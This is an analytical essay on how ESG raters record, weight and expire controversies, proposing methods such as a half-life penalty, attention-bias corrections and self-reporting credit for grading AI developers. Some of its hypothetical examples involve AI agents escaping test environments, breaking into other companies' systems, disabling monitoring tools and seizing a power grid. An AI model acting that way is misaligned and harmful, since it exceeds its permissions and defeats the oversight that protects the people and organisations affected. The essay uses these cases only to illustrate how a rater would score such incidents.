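Suppose an AI developer is directly involved in a Severe case and has no other cases. Critics last mention the case in public on October 1, 2026, and the developer does nothing about it. Under MSCI's current rules, the developer scores 1, an orange flag, until October 2028. The case is then Concluded, and the score rises to 3, a yellow flag. In October 2029, MSCI archives the case and the developer scores 10, the same as a company that has never had a case.

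Sustainalytics typically archives an incident after three years without an update, so one last updated on October 1, 2026 would also be archived in October 2029. But an analyst can keep an incident indefinitely if it is part of an ongoing pattern of similar incidents. This exception is useful for grading conduct, because an old incident is stronger evidence about a company that has since repeated it.

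Counting from the last update could keep an incident on the record longer if the developer settles a lawsuit over it. Analysts might record a 2028 settlement as an update, and the incident would then stay on the record until 2031. The settlement could still help the developer, since Sustainalytics considers remediation when it grades an event's impact.

RepRisk's index falls much faster. It stays constant for 14 days after a significant incident and then drops by 25 points every two months until it reaches 25. It then takes another 18 months to reach zero. If the incident raised the developer's index to 60, the index would fall to 25 in early January 2027 and to zero in July 2028. Even an index of 100 would reach zero in about two years if no new incidents appeared.

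An incident affects RepRisk's letter grade for longer than it affects the index, because the grade uses the index's highest value in the past two years. That peak would stay at 60 until the middle of October 2028. By its definition, the peak should then follow the index's decline two years later, reaching 25 in January 2029 and zero in July 2030. The incident could therefore affect the letter grade for almost four years.

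LSEG's older model assigns each controversy to a fiscal year. If the developer's fiscal year ends in December, a controversy from October 2026 first counts toward the score for 2025, the last completed year. It moves to the 2026 score when that year ends. Once the 2027 score replaces the 2026 score, the controversy no longer affects the developer's current score unless there have been new developments, such as a lawsuit or a fine.

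The date of an incident therefore determines how long it counts, regardless of its severity. An incident on January 1, 2026, would affect the latest score for about two years, while one on December 31 would affect it for about one.

| Provider | What happens to the case if nothing new is reported |
|---|---|
| MSCI, current rules | Scores 1 until October 2028 and 3 until October 2029, then disappears |
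| Sustainalytics | Typically archived in October 2029, but can stay indefinitely as part of a pattern |
| RepRisk, index starting at 60 | Falls to 25 in January 2027 and to zero in July 2028 |
| RepRisk, letter grade | Uses a peak of 60 until October 2028, then a falling peak until July 2030 |
| LSEG, older model | Leaves the latest score once fiscal 2027 is complete, around the start of 2028 |

An investor who looked up the developer in January 2029 would find a yellow flag at one rater and an index of zero at another for the same unremedied case.

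A case can stop counting toward a company's score and still be available to readers. RepRisk's company reports show incidents over the past two years and the past ten, so an investor could read about the developer's case until 2036. This is a good arrangement for grading AI developers too, because readers who think the rater's period is too short can look at the older cases and judge for themselves.

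### MSCI's 2025 revision

MSCI's periods used to be longer. MSCI (2025), the edition of its method from April of that year, allowed Moderate and Severe cases to conclude after two years without criticism or updates. It gave no such period for Very Severe cases. A revision in October 2025 shortened the timeline:

| Severity | Time from last criticism to archive, April 2025 rules | Time from last criticism to archive, current rules |
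|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 year from opening | 1 year from opening |
| Moderate | 3 years | 2 years |
| Severe | 5 years | 3 years |
| Very Severe | No automatic conclusion; 3 years in the archive queue after the case concluded | 4 years |

Under the April 2025 rules, the developer's Severe case would have stayed on its profile until October 2031, two years longer than under the current rules. The change is greatest for Very Severe cases. A company directly involved in one used to keep its red flag until it resolved the case, but it can now lose the flag by waiting three years for the criticism to stop counting.

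The revision also ended a status called Historical Concern, under which MSCI could keep a high-profile concluded case on a company's profile without letting it affect the score. This removed the main way for readers to see a serious old case after it had lapsed.

Finally, MSCI dropped its deduction for repeated cases. A company with three or more cases above Minor in one theme, such as privacy or product safety, used to lose one point on that theme. Suppose customers misuse a developer's model in three ways, and each misuse leads to a Moderate, Indirect, Ongoing case. Each case scores 5, so the developer would get a green flag today. The old rule would have lowered the score to 4, a yellow flag.

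That deduction was small and did not affect a company that already had an orange or red flag in the theme. Under the method it replaced in June 2022, MSCI considered more fully why incidents happened. That method separated structural cases from non-structural ones, as did the deductions in MSCI's 2024 ESG rating. Ignored warnings or similar incidents at several sites were signs of a structural case, while cases that seemed to result from bad luck or a rogue employee usually scored one point better.

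MSCI describes the October 2025 changes as minor in its change log. They may make scores simpler and more current. But if companies with several past incidents are more likely to have another, the changes removed information that investors could use.

### Evidence on repeat offending

The most relevant research is by Simon Glossner, a finance scholar then at the University of Virginia, who summarized it in *ESG Incidents and Shareholder Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). He used more than 80,000 RepRisk news reports about incidents at listed US companies between 2007 and 2017. The sample covered 2,848 companies, according to LeCompte's *Poor Firm Management and Stock Returns*. Glossner calculated a past incident rate for each company, reflecting how frequent and severe its incidents had been, and tested what the rate predicted.

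Companies with higher past incident rates later had more incidents and lower operating profits. An earlier version of the work, described in Advisor Perspectives' *Bad ESG News Predicts Poor Stock Performance* (2021), found that high-risk companies had more incidents the following year than low- or medium-risk companies.

Investors seem to have underestimated how much a company's past incidents raise the likelihood of new ones. In Glossner's summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, a portfolio of US companies with high incident rates underperformed the market by about 3.5% a year, and a European portfolio did so by 2.5%. Quantpedia's *ESG Incidents and Shareholder Value* quotes his breakdown of the US figure. About 1.4 percentage points a year came when the companies announced their earnings, and about 0.7 points came when news broke of further incidents. The 0.7 points, a fifth of the total, are the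 most direct evidence on repeat offending, because they suggest that the new incidents surprised investors.

Glossner also found that conventional ESG ratings differed more for companies with many past incidents. Some raters evidently gave these companies low grades while others did not.

These results support keeping an incident on the record for some time, but they don't show how long. Glossner's summary gives no figure for how much a past incident raises the chance of another, or for how quickly that effect fades. He also warns that a third factor could explain the link between incidents and returns, or that companies expecting poor results might cut their ESG spending. Because the incident data come from news reports, some of the repetition may reflect reporters' continued interest in the same companies.

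Another study suggests that poor risk management is a cause. RepRisk (2022) reports that Moody's Analytics examined more than 3,000 public companies from 2013 to 2019 and found that a weak culture of ESG risk management was among the top characteristics of those with more incidents. This account deserves some caution because it comes from a press release by RepRisk, which sells the data Moody's used. But the finding is plausible, and it would explain why incidents recur after a company has fixed the immediate cause of each one.

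Glossner gives BP as an example. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the company had a refinery explosion in Texas City, pipeline leaks in Alaska, frequent safety violations and a case over attempts to manipulate the propane market. MSCI's old deduction might have missed much of this pattern, because it counted only cases within one theme, and BP's cases would probably have fallen under several. A rater looking for weak management should therefore compare incidents by cause as well as by type of harm.

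### What should lapse for an AI developer

The cause also determines how quickly an AI incident becomes out of date. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice because of a flaw in one model, and the developer replaces that model with one that answers the same questions safely. Two years later, the incident is only weak evidence of the risk to users. Now suppose an agent breaks into another company's system after managers ignored warnings that it tended to leave its test environment. Withdrawing the agent doesn't change how the managers respond to warnings, so the incident is still informative when the developer releases its next agent.

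MSCI's former distinction between structural and non-structural cases would help a rater separate these incidents. The rater would still need to check that a flawed model was no longer in use. If the developer published the model's weights, people can keep running their copies after it stops offering the model. A successor trained with similar data and methods may have the same flaw, so a new version number is not evidence that the developer fixed it.

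There is a good case for short periods. AI developers replace their models often, and a young company's staff and procedures can change a great deal in two years. A long period also favors new companies over older ones, since a developer founded last year has had little time to accumulate incidents. And if a developer can't improve its rating by fixing a problem, it has less reason to fix it.

Investors can press for such repairs. *Incident-Driven ESG Engagement* (Liang, Sun and Tham, 2026) studied the private records of a large European asset manager and found that prominent incidents strongly prompted it to engage with companies, partly because they revealed weaknesses it hadn't known about. The manager also approached companies whose competitors had had incidents. Investors have more influence if a company can improve its score by acting on their advice.

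One argument for counting incidents over a long period is that an AI developer may have only one or two serious ones that become public. If those lapse after a year, the rater has little evidence left to compare with the company's policies. A mining company with dozens of sites, by contrast, may have enough accidents in one year to show how it operates. Investigations can also be slow, so a short period could end soon after the most useful evidence appeared.

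AI developers change their leaders less often than their models. Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since its founding in 2021, and Sam Altman has run OpenAI since 2019, apart from a few days in 2023. If the same people still decide how much testing a model needs and when to release it, a three-year-old management failure is better evidence of how the company behaves now than a three-year-old flaw in a model. A new chief executive might weaken that evidence, but wouldn't prove that the company had changed.

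A rater can accommodate both arguments by counting model flaws for a short period and management failures for a long one. When an incident involves both kinds of problem, the rater can divide the penalty between them.

### A half-life with a repair test

With a fixed expiry date, a case can count in full one day and not at all the next. A half-life avoids this by reducing the penalty gradually. It is the time an incident takes to lose half its weight. LSEG's newer model also gives older events less weight, but time alone reduces them. For AI developers, the rater could start the clock only when someone independent has verified the repair:

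> points lost = starting penalty × 0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*)

Here *t* is the number of years since the verified repair and *h* is the half-life in years. Until the repair, *t* is zero and the developer loses the full penalty. The table shows a starting penalty of 20 points, with a half-life of one year for a flaw in a model and three years for a failure of management:

| Years since verified repair | Points lost for a flaw in a model | Points lost for a failure of management |
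|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 5 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 6.3 |

The rater could close the case when the penalty has fallen to a quarter of its starting value. That takes two half-lives, so a model flaw would count for two years after it is fixed and a management failure for six.

Suppose three developers each have the same management failure on October 1, 2026. The first has a verified repair after six months, the second has one after two years, and the third never has one. On October 1, 2029, they lose 11.2, 15.9 and 20 points respectively. Under its current rules, MSCI could have archived all three cases by then if the cases were Severe and nobody had criticized the developers since the day of the failure.

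The formula also penalizes repeated failures more heavily without a separate rule. A developer with three such failures, repaired today, one year ago and two years ago, loses 48.5 points, while a developer with only the oldest one loses 12.6. A stricter rater could follow Sustainalytics' approach to patterns and restore the full weight of earlier failures when a similar one occurs, so the developer with three failures would lose 60 points. This seems justified when the new failure has the same cause as an earlier one, because the recurrence shows that the earlier repair didn't work.

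The rule depends on what counts as a verified repair. For a flaw in a model, an independent evaluator could repeat the conditions of the incident and confirm that neither the current model nor its successor fails the same way. For a management failure, the evaluator would need to see a specific change, such as giving the safety team authority to stop a test, and evidence that staff had used it. A new paragraph in the safety framework would not be enough, since the policy score already gives credit for that. A period without further incidents would support the finding only if the developer's monitoring could have detected them.

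If a court or a competent investigation rejects an allegation, the rater should remove the penalty at once, because there is nothing to repair. A small developer may struggle to find or pay for an evaluator, so it could keep a penalty for a problem it has fixed. The rater could reduce this risk by accepting a narrow test of the original failure instead of a full audit.

The half-lives of one and three years are only illustrations. A rater could estimate better half-lives by checking how well incidents of different ages predict new incidents. A dozen AI developers would provide too few incidents for this, but RepRisk's records go back to January 2007 and cover many industries. Estimates from software companies or drug makers would be an imperfect guide to frontier AI, but the rater could start with them and revise them as AI developers' own records grew.

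## Correcting for uneven media attention

Reporters follow some companies much more closely than others, so those companies' incidents are more likely to be recorded. The resulting error is called *attention bias*, and it can distort any estimate of how well old incidents predict new ones.

### Where attention enters a score

Media attention affects a score when raters find, grade and close incidents. A rater that screens published sources cannot find an incident that nobody has reported publicly.

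Some raters count attention as part of the grade. RepRisk records the reach of the source, and until September 2025 Sustainalytics considered an incident's notoriety. MSCI can grade the scale of a governance case by who criticizes the company. If two influential groups condemn a well-known developer for omitting a promised safety report, the case can score 4, a yellow flag. The same omission at an obscure developer would probably score 6, a green flag, if only one little-known campaigner noticed it.

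MSCI's lapse rule also depends on attention. A Severe case from October 2026 that critics never raise again lapses in October 2029, but a similar case against a famous developer that critics raise every year until October 2030 doesn't lapse until October 2033.

These effects multiply. Suppose a famous developer and an obscure one each have two Severe incidents a year. The rater finds 80% of the famous developer's incidents and keeps each for seven years, but it finds 20% of the obscure developer's and keeps each for three. After seven years, the famous developer has about 11 cases on its profile and the obscure one has about one. MSCI's company score depends only on the worst case, so this gap would affect it less than a score based on the number of cases.

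### Evidence of attention bias

Ralf Barkemeyer, Christophe Revelli and Anatole Douaud found that companies with headquarters in English-speaking countries were five times more likely than average to appear in a controversy, and those in French-speaking countries three times more likely. These figures come from *Selection Bias in ESG Controversies as a Risk for Sustainable Investors*, a summary of their article by the French asset manager Mirova. The researchers blame raters' reliance on a narrow set of media sources. They consider controversy data unreliable except, to some extent, for large companies based in France, the UK or the US.

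Bias may not explain all of these ratios. American companies face many lawsuits, for example, some of them over real misconduct. But a fivefold difference is large, and at least one big rater's sources fit the researchers' explanation. LSEG takes its controversies mostly from Reuters News, with additions from other news agencies and regulators.

Mirova notes that better software for collecting and translating text could change the results. Such software would help find stories published only in Korean or Portuguese, but not incidents that nobody reported. Unreported incidents are the greater danger with Chinese AI developers, because the state controls much of the press. An American and a Chinese developer with the same number of reported incidents have probably not had the same number of actual incidents.

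In a master's thesis at Aalto University, *Predicting ESG Controversies*, Suomela (2024) tested which company characteristics predict a controversy one or two years later. The thesis used 76,077 annual observations of listed companies in 94 countries from Refinitiv, now part of LSEG. A statistical method for selecting among many possible predictors ranked revenue and total assets as the strongest. A headquarters in Britain predicted more controversies than one in any other country, and industries that sell to consumers had more controversies than most.

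The link between company size and controversies is ambiguous evidence of bias, since a company with more factories and customers has more opportunities to harm someone. Suomela also found more controversies at companies whose shares had recently done exceptionally well or badly, which is harder to explain by conduct. A company in financial trouble might cut corners, but a soaring share price attracts reporters and has no obvious way of causing misconduct.

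Dorfleitner, Kreuzer and Sparrer (2020) studied small companies with clean records in *ESG controversies and controversial ESG*. They used the forerunner of LSEG's older controversy score for an average of about 2,500 companies a month between 2002 and 2018. Each month they put the 10% of companies with the best controversy scores into an equally weighted portfolio and compared its returns with those predicted by a standard financial model. The global portfolio returned almost 7% a year more than the model predicted.

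That result came mostly from small companies. When Dorfleitner and colleagues split the sample at the median market value, the smaller companies with the best scores beat the prediction by 0.87% a month and the larger ones by 0.22%. They conclude that small companies without scandals "fly under the radar" and that investors undervalue them.

The study measures share returns, so it does not directly test whether small companies' incidents go unreported. A company with a clean record may have behaved well without investors noticing, or reporters may have missed its misconduct. The records seem to contain some information, because shares of the small companies with the best scores outperformed those with the worst by 0.44% a month.

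Dorfleitner and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.31 between policy scores and controversy scores, so companies with better policies tended to have worse incident records. Media attention could produce this pattern even if no company were hypocritical, because large companies publish more about themselves and reporters write more about them. But size probably doesn't explain all of it, because in Suomela's data higher ESG scores predicted more controversies even among companies of similar size.

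The press may also miss minor incidents more often than serious ones, particularly at small companies. Suomela cites a working paper by Cui and Docherty (2020) on American share prices around the time of bad ESG news. Prices fell by about 2% at small companies, 1% at medium-sized ones and 0.5% at the largest. One possible explanation is that a small company's incident has to be serious before anyone reports it. Another is that the same incident does more financial damage to a small company.

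### A model of detection

A simple model shows how attention can reverse a comparison:

> reported incidents = true incidents × detection probability

This example ignores the policy scores given to Developers A and B earlier. Suppose the press follows Developer A closely. It has 10 incidents in a year, each with a 0.8 chance of reaching the rater, so the rater records about 8. Developer B gets little coverage and has 20 incidents, each with a 0.2 chance, so the rater records about 4. Developer A therefore appears to have twice as many incidents as Developer B, although it has half as many.

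If the rater knew the detection probabilities, it could divide the reported incident counts by them to recover the true numbers, but it doesn't know them. A wrong guess matters most for the company with little coverage. If the rater guessed 0.4 for Developer B, it would conclude that both developers had 10 incidents.

Dividing also magnifies random variation. Developer B could easily have two or six reported incidents in a given year instead of four, and dividing by 0.2 would give estimates of 10 or 30. A difference of two reported incidents changes Developer A's estimate by only 2.5.

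A clean record is the hardest to correct, because zero divided by any probability is still zero. If each developer had five incidents in a year, the chance that none reached the rater would be about one in three for Developer B and about one in 3,000 for Developer A. A clean record is therefore good evidence that Developer A had few incidents, but weak evidence that Developer B did. LSEG's older model would give both developers a perfect controversy score of 100.

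The model leaves out false accusations, which probably also increase with fame. If three people wrongly accuse Developer A, a rater that doesn't check allegations will count 11 incidents, and dividing by 0.8 will not remove the extra three. The model also treats conduct and attention as unrelated. A company that expects reporters to catch misconduct may take more care, so obscure companies with few recorded incidents could be among the worst.

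### LSEG's corrections for company size

LSEG is unusual in publishing a numerical correction for attention bias. Its older model multiplies the number of controversies by a weight that depends on the company's market value:

| Market value | Weight for each controversy |
|---|---|
| Under $2 billion | 1 |
| $2 billion to under $10 billion | 0.67 |
| $10 billion or more | 0.33 |

LSEG weights controversies by company size, so three at a large company count about as much as one at a small company. It explains that large companies attract more media attention, but it set the weights by dividing 1 into thirds rather than by measuring that attention.

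If Developer A is in the largest class and Developer B in the smallest, their adjusted counts are 2.6 and 4, which puts them in the right order. If both are worth more than $10 billion, the counts are 2.6 and 1.3, and Developer A still looks twice as bad. A developer worth $15 billion gets the same weight as one worth $1.5 trillion, so the correction doesn't account for large differences in size among leading AI developers. Adjusted counts also change abruptly at the class boundaries. A company with six controversies would see its count fall from 4 to 2 if its market value rose from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion.

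The newer model has no classes. It applies this formula to the average of a company's ten category scores:

> controversy score = 1,081 × (average category score + 1) ÷ (market value)^0.2117, up to a maximum of 5

Market value here is an average over the past two years. LSEG obtained the exponent by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of companies' market values and the logarithms of their average category scores plus 1. The line gives the expected controversy score for a company of a given size, and dividing by that score removes the relationship with size.

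Before the score is capped at 5, a tenfold increase in market value lowers it by a factor of about 1.6, and a hundredfold increase lowers it by a factor of about 2.7. A company with the maximum score in one category and no controversies in the others would get the same score as a company ten times as large with nearly three categories at the maximum.

The formula is safer for comparing companies than for calculating a score. As printed, it gives a positive result for a company with no controversies, although LSEG says such a company scores 0. The document also doesn't state whether market value is in dollars, thousands or millions, and the choice of unit would change the result.

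The newer correction does distinguish between developers worth more than $10 billion, but it is weaker than the older one. When a company grows from just under $2 billion to $10 billion, the older model cuts its controversies by a factor of 3 and the newer one by about 1.4. If the newer factor applied directly to the number of incidents, Developer A would have to be worth about 26 times as much as Developer B for the two to look equal, and about 700 times as much for the scores to reflect that Developer B had twice as many incidents.

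Market value is also a poor guide to how much attention one part of a company receives. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so the formula would use the value of the whole group, including its search and advertising businesses. A stand-alone developer with the same AI products and press coverage would get a smaller discount.

### Whether larger companies cause more harm

LSEG's newer method treats the entire relationship between size and controversies as bias, but some of it must reflect real differences in harm. A chatbot with 100 million users will probably injure more people than an equally safe one with a million users, and a correction for size would hide some of those injuries.

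The right correction depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone concerned with total harm needs the true number of incidents, which means correcting for uneven detection but not for the developer's size, while someone judging how careful a developer is needs the number of incidents relative to how much people use its products.

Scaling by usage does not remove attention bias, though. The table gives Developer A 100 million users and Developer B 50 million:

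| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 8 | 4 |
| Reported incidents per million users | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| True incidents | 10 | 20 |
| True incidents per million users | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Developer A and Developer B have the same number of reported incidents per user, but Developer B poses four times the risk to each user. A rater has to correct for how often each developer's incidents are detected, as well as for how much its products are used.

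The measure of usage should fit the type of incident. The number of users makes sense for bad medical advice. For AI agents that break into other companies' systems, the number of tasks the agents carried out would be better. An agent that escapes during training has no customers, so the rater would need to know how many training or test runs the developer conducted. Most of these figures come from the developers, who choose what to count.

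A rater shouldn't scale the most serious incidents by usage. If an agent took control of a power grid, the people who depended on the grid would be in the same danger whether the developer had a million customers or a billion.

### Developers without a market value

Privately held developers have no share price, so LSEG's corrections don't work for them. LSEG has ESG data on 1,300 private companies but mentions scores only for public ones. The nearest substitute is the valuation from a developer's latest funding round, which may be many months old and reflects terms the developer negotiated with a few investors. It can also change suddenly. If a developer's valuation tripled, LSEG's newer formula would eventually lower its controversy score by about a fifth, even if its conduct stayed the same.

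Revenue is steadier, and Suomela's results suggest it predicts controversies well. But some private developers don't publish it, and a developer can be famous long before it earns much. DeepSeek, a private Chinese company with a small staff, was front-page news around the world in January 2025.

A better approach would be to measure attention directly, by counting articles about each developer's product launches, hiring and funding in the same outlets that the rater searches for incidents. The count should exclude articles about the incidents themselves, because otherwise coverage of a scandal would reduce the weight given to it. This count shows which developers reporters follow most closely, and it works for listed companies, private companies and divisions such as Google DeepMind. It does not give the probability of detection, since a developer with four times as many articles is not necessarily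 four times as likely to get caught.

### The penalty on openness

For incidents inside a developer's own systems, press coverage matters less than whether the developer publishes them. Suppose Developers C and D each have ten incidents in which an agent disables a monitoring tool. Developer C describes all ten in its system cards, while Developer D publishes nothing and one of its incidents leaks. A rater that reads system cards would record ten incidents for Developer C and one for Developer D, even though the developers differ only in how honestly they reported.

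Somoza López, in *ESG disclosure and controversy incidence*, found a similar pattern among 141 listed energy companies between 2018 and 2022. Companies that published sustainability reports had more observed controversies. Somoza López interprets this to mean that disclosure makes a company more visible and invites scrutiny. The relationship was stronger in countries whose institutions were better able to monitor companies, which fits that interpretation.

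A company might also start publishing such reports because it is already in trouble. Somoza López used a statistical method meant to reduce this problem, but some of the more detailed models did less well on that method's tests. A sustainability report is much broader than an account of an agent's misbehavior, so the size of the effect may not be the same for AI developers.

Companies that reported under a common standard, particularly the Global Reporting Initiative's, had fewer controversies, though they may simply have been better run. The result still gives some reason to hope that AI developers might attract less unfair criticism if they published incidents in a common format, since readers could compare one developer's report with another's.

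### Credit for self-reporting

A rater could reduce the penalty for incidents that a developer reports before anyone else does. The reduction has to be large when outsiders are unlikely to find out. If an incident carries a 20-point penalty and has a 0.2 chance of being discovered, a developer that stays silent loses 4 points on average. A developer that cares only about its rating will report the incident only if the penalty for a reported incident is less than 4 points.

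| Chance that outsiders find the incident | Average loss from staying silent | Discount needed to make reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 points | More than 20% |
| 0.5 | 10 points | More than 50% |
| 0.2 | 4 points | More than 80% |
| 0.05 | 1 point | More than 95% |

A higher penalty for concealment would help. If the rater deducted 40 points for a concealed incident, a developer that stayed silent with a 0.2 chance of discovery would lose 8 points on average, and a discount of just over 60% for disclosure would be enough to make reporting the better choice. To apply the higher penalty, the rater would need evidence that the developer knew about the incident and had time to report it.

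Developers also have reasons outside the rating to speak or stay silent, including legal duties, lawsuits and customers' trust. The table is therefore only a rough guide, but it suggests that a discount as small as 10% would rarely change a developer's decision.

With large discounts, a developer could also have many serious incidents and lose few points by reporting them all. The rater can limit this by giving the full discount only for the first incident with a given cause. It can also leave the severity grade unchanged and apply the discount only to the points lost, so readers can still see how serious the incident was.

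American aviation has used a similar arrangement for decades. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension. However, those reports are confidential, a protection that a public rating cannot provide.

### Searching equally hard for every developer

A rater covering only a dozen developers can search for each one's incidents in the same way. It could spend the same number of hours on each, use the same search terms in the relevant languages, and read the same kinds of court records, system cards and incident databases. It should also ask every developer the same questions and publish the answers.

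This would equalize the rater's effort but not the material available to it. Suppose only 30% of Developer B's incidents leave any public trace, and the rater's usual search finds two-thirds of those, which gives the detection probability of 0.2. A perfect search would raise that probability to 0.3, so the rater would find 6 incidents for Developer B instead of 4, still fewer than Developer A's 8.

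To go further, the rater needs evidence that doesn't depend on reporters. An independent evaluator could inspect the same number of randomly chosen agent logs at each developer and count the incidents in them. Random selection would prevent a developer from offering only its best logs, if the evaluator could confirm that the sample was drawn from a complete set. This would be expensive and require every developer's consent, but it would reduce attention bias when the evidence is collected rather than correct for it afterward.

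### Estimating how many incidents were missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A rater can use this method, called capture-recapture, by treating two lists of incidents as the two catches:

> estimated total = incidents on list 1 × incidents on list 2 ÷ incidents on both lists

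Suppose one database has 12 incidents for a developer, another has 10, and six appear in both. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. The two databases contain 16 different incidents, so about four are probably missing from both. The first database has six of the ten incidents in the second, so its estimated chance of finding an incident is about 0.6.

The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. News-based databases violate this assumption because they tend to include famous incidents and miss obscure ones. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A list from court filings and a list from security researchers would be more independent.

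Comparing two outside lists cannot reveal incidents that outsiders had no chance of seeing, such as an agent's misbehavior during training. The estimate is also unstable when there are few incidents. If a developer has three incidents on one list and two on the other, the estimated total is six if one incident appears on both lists and three if two do. If none do, the formula gives no estimate. A rater should therefore pool incidents across developers and estimate a detection probability for each type of incident, instead of calculating a separate total for each company.

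### Publishing a confidence grade

A rater that cannot remove the bias can still tell readers how much of a developer's conduct it was able to see. It could do this with a confidence grade based on how many independent sources follow the developer, whether the developer reports its own incidents, and whether an outside evaluator has access to its logs.

The rater could also publish a range for each developer's true number of incidents. If it thinks Developer A's detection probability is between 0.7 and 0.9, eight reported incidents imply a true number of about 9 to 11. If Developer B's is between 0.1 and 0.4, four reported incidents imply 10 to 40. Readers would see that Developer B's shorter record is no reason to prefer it. The ranges would depend on the rater's judgment about detection, so it should publish the reasons for that judgment.

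Many readers will look only at the headline score, so a confidence grade beside it would do little to discourage secrecy. The rater could therefore cap the incident score when confidence is low. With a cap of 70 out of 100, a silent developer with no known incidents would score 70. A developer that disclosed an incident that lowered its score by 20 points and let an evaluator check its logs would score 80. The cap would penalize a small, careful developer that the press ignores, but that developer could avoid it by giving an evaluator the same access, especially if the rater paid for the inspection.

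## Whether controversy scores measure conduct

Nobody has a complete record of what companies do, so researchers can't check controversy scores against it. Instead, they compare raters with each other or compare scores with later outcomes such as pollution violations, bad news and falling profits. Most of these studies cover full ESG ratings, and only a few examine the incident record separately.

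### Agreement between raters

Raters that measure the same thing well should give a company similar scores. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for 924 companies in 2014. The six included MSCI, Sustainalytics and the businesses that now belong to LSEG and S&P Global. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean unrelated scores. The correlation for credit ratings was 0.99. A company in Sustainalytics' top 10% could score below average with another rater.

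Agreement was weaker on social scores (0.42) and governance scores (0.30) than on environmental scores (0.53). Most controversies at an AI developer would probably be social or governance matters.

To find out why the raters disagreed, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and product safety, and estimated how each rater combined them. Differences in measurement explained 56% of the disagreement. For example, one rater might judge labor practices by staff turnover and another by the number of labor lawsuits. Differences in scope, such as whether a rater considers lobbying, explained 38%. Differences in weights explained only 6%, so raters would still disagree if they all used the same weights.

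Raters disagreed even on some simple facts. Their scores for whether a company had separate people as chair and chief executive had a correlation of only 0.59. The researchers also found a "rater effect", in which a company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with the same rater in others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. It could also affect incident records if analysts who admire a developer's safety framework grade its incidents more leniently.

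The study sorted indicators by subject and not by source, so it doesn't show how well raters agree on controversies alone. Three of the six raters had an indicator for environmental fines, and its estimated weight in the overall rating was zero for all three. This suggests that some raters gave misconduct little influence, but the method can also assign a zero when other categories already contain the same information. The data are also 12 years old, and several raters have changed their methods since.

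A study of controversy flags alone would have to account for their rarity. If a second rater gave its worst score to as few companies as MSCI did in Aviva Investors' count, but to completely different ones, the two raters would still agree on more than 99% of companies. A more useful figure would be the share of companies flagged by one rater that the other also flagged.

Ratings can be useful even when raters disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores are noisy but informative, especially about share returns. They oppose a single standard rating because it would make an imperfect measure permanent and companies could manipulate it. Averaging several ratings can reduce the noise, but it works less well for incident records, because raters that read the same newspapers miss many of the same incidents.

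### Predicting later incidents

The most convincing test of a score uses an outcome that neither raters nor reporters produce, such as violations found by regulators. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) applied this test to environmental ratings from KLD, an American firm now part of MSCI. KLD recorded each company's "strengths" and "concerns" separately. Companies with more concerns had slightly more pollution and regulatory violations in later years, while strengths didn't accurately predict either.

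KLD's concerns, which are its negative marks, resemble an incident record. According to *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth* (Krüger, 2015), KLD relied heavily on reported events in assigning strengths and concerns, although it also used interviews and questionnaires. Only the concerns helped predict later violations, which supports keeping bad conduct separate from good policies. But the effect was small, and regulators measure pollution far more thoroughly than anyone measures harm from AI.

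Full ESG ratings may predict news too. Mirova's *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News* summarizes a study by George Serafeim and Aaron Yoon, who matched scores from three raters with daily news about thousands of companies up to 2018. Companies with higher average scores later received more favorable news, though the scores were less predictive when the raters disagreed. In another study by the same researchers, summarized by the CFA Institute, MSCI's score alone predicted future ESG news.

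These results seem to conflict with Suomela's thesis, in which higher ESG scores predicted more controversies even among companies of similar size. However, Serafeim and Yoon's outcome measure included good news as well as bad, and a company with a skilled publicity department can generate favorable stories without preventing any accidents.

It is also hard to tell which part of a full rating predicts bad news. In *ESG news, future cash flows, and firm value*, Derrien, Krueger and colleagues (2022) used RepRisk's records of 76,541 incidents at 8,054 companies in 45 countries and found that ratings from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Refinitiv tended to be lower after incidents. A full rating therefore reflects some past incidents, which may be why it predicts bad news, even if the company's policies predict nothing.

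Derrien and colleagues also confirmed in this wider sample that past incidents predict new ones, as Glossner had found for American companies. Glossner argues on CLS Blue Sky Blog that an incident record could predict future incidents better than a conventional rating, because it captures poor practices directly. A researcher could test this by estimating how much each part contributes:

> later violations = *a* + *b* × policy score + *c* × past incidents + effects of size and industry

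If *c* is clearly above zero, the incident record adds information that the policy score lacks. The violations should come from inspections that cover all the companies equally rather than from the news, where attention bias could inflate *c*.

### Predicting financial losses

Many more studies ask whether incidents cost shareholders money, since share prices are easy to obtain. Krüger examined 2,116 events at 745 American companies between 2001 and 2007, of which 1,542 were negative. For each event, he calculated how much the share price moved beyond what the market's movement would predict:

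> abnormal return = company's return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

He estimated *a* and *b* from the company's share price before the event. Over the 11 days around a negative event, the average abnormal return was −0.88%. Losses were largest for events affecting local communities (−2.14%) and the environment (−1.54%). Events involving human rights or diversity had no statistically significant effect.

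Serafeim and Yoon (2022), in *Which Corporate ESG News Does the Market React To?*, studied 109,014 daily observations of 3,109 companies. Stock prices reacted only to news on financially material topics, and they reacted more when the news received more coverage.

Derrien and colleagues found that in months when a company had at least one incident on record from the past six months, analysts cut their forecast of its profits three years ahead by an extra 0.15%, or about 1% over the whole period. The cuts were larger after two or more incidents. Analysts mainly expected lower sales rather than higher costs, and they reacted more strongly in industries that sell to consumers. Yao, one of the researchers, reports in *ESG News, Future Cash Flows, and Firm Value*, a summary of the published article, that actual sales and earnings also fell after incidents, so the analysts seem to have been right.

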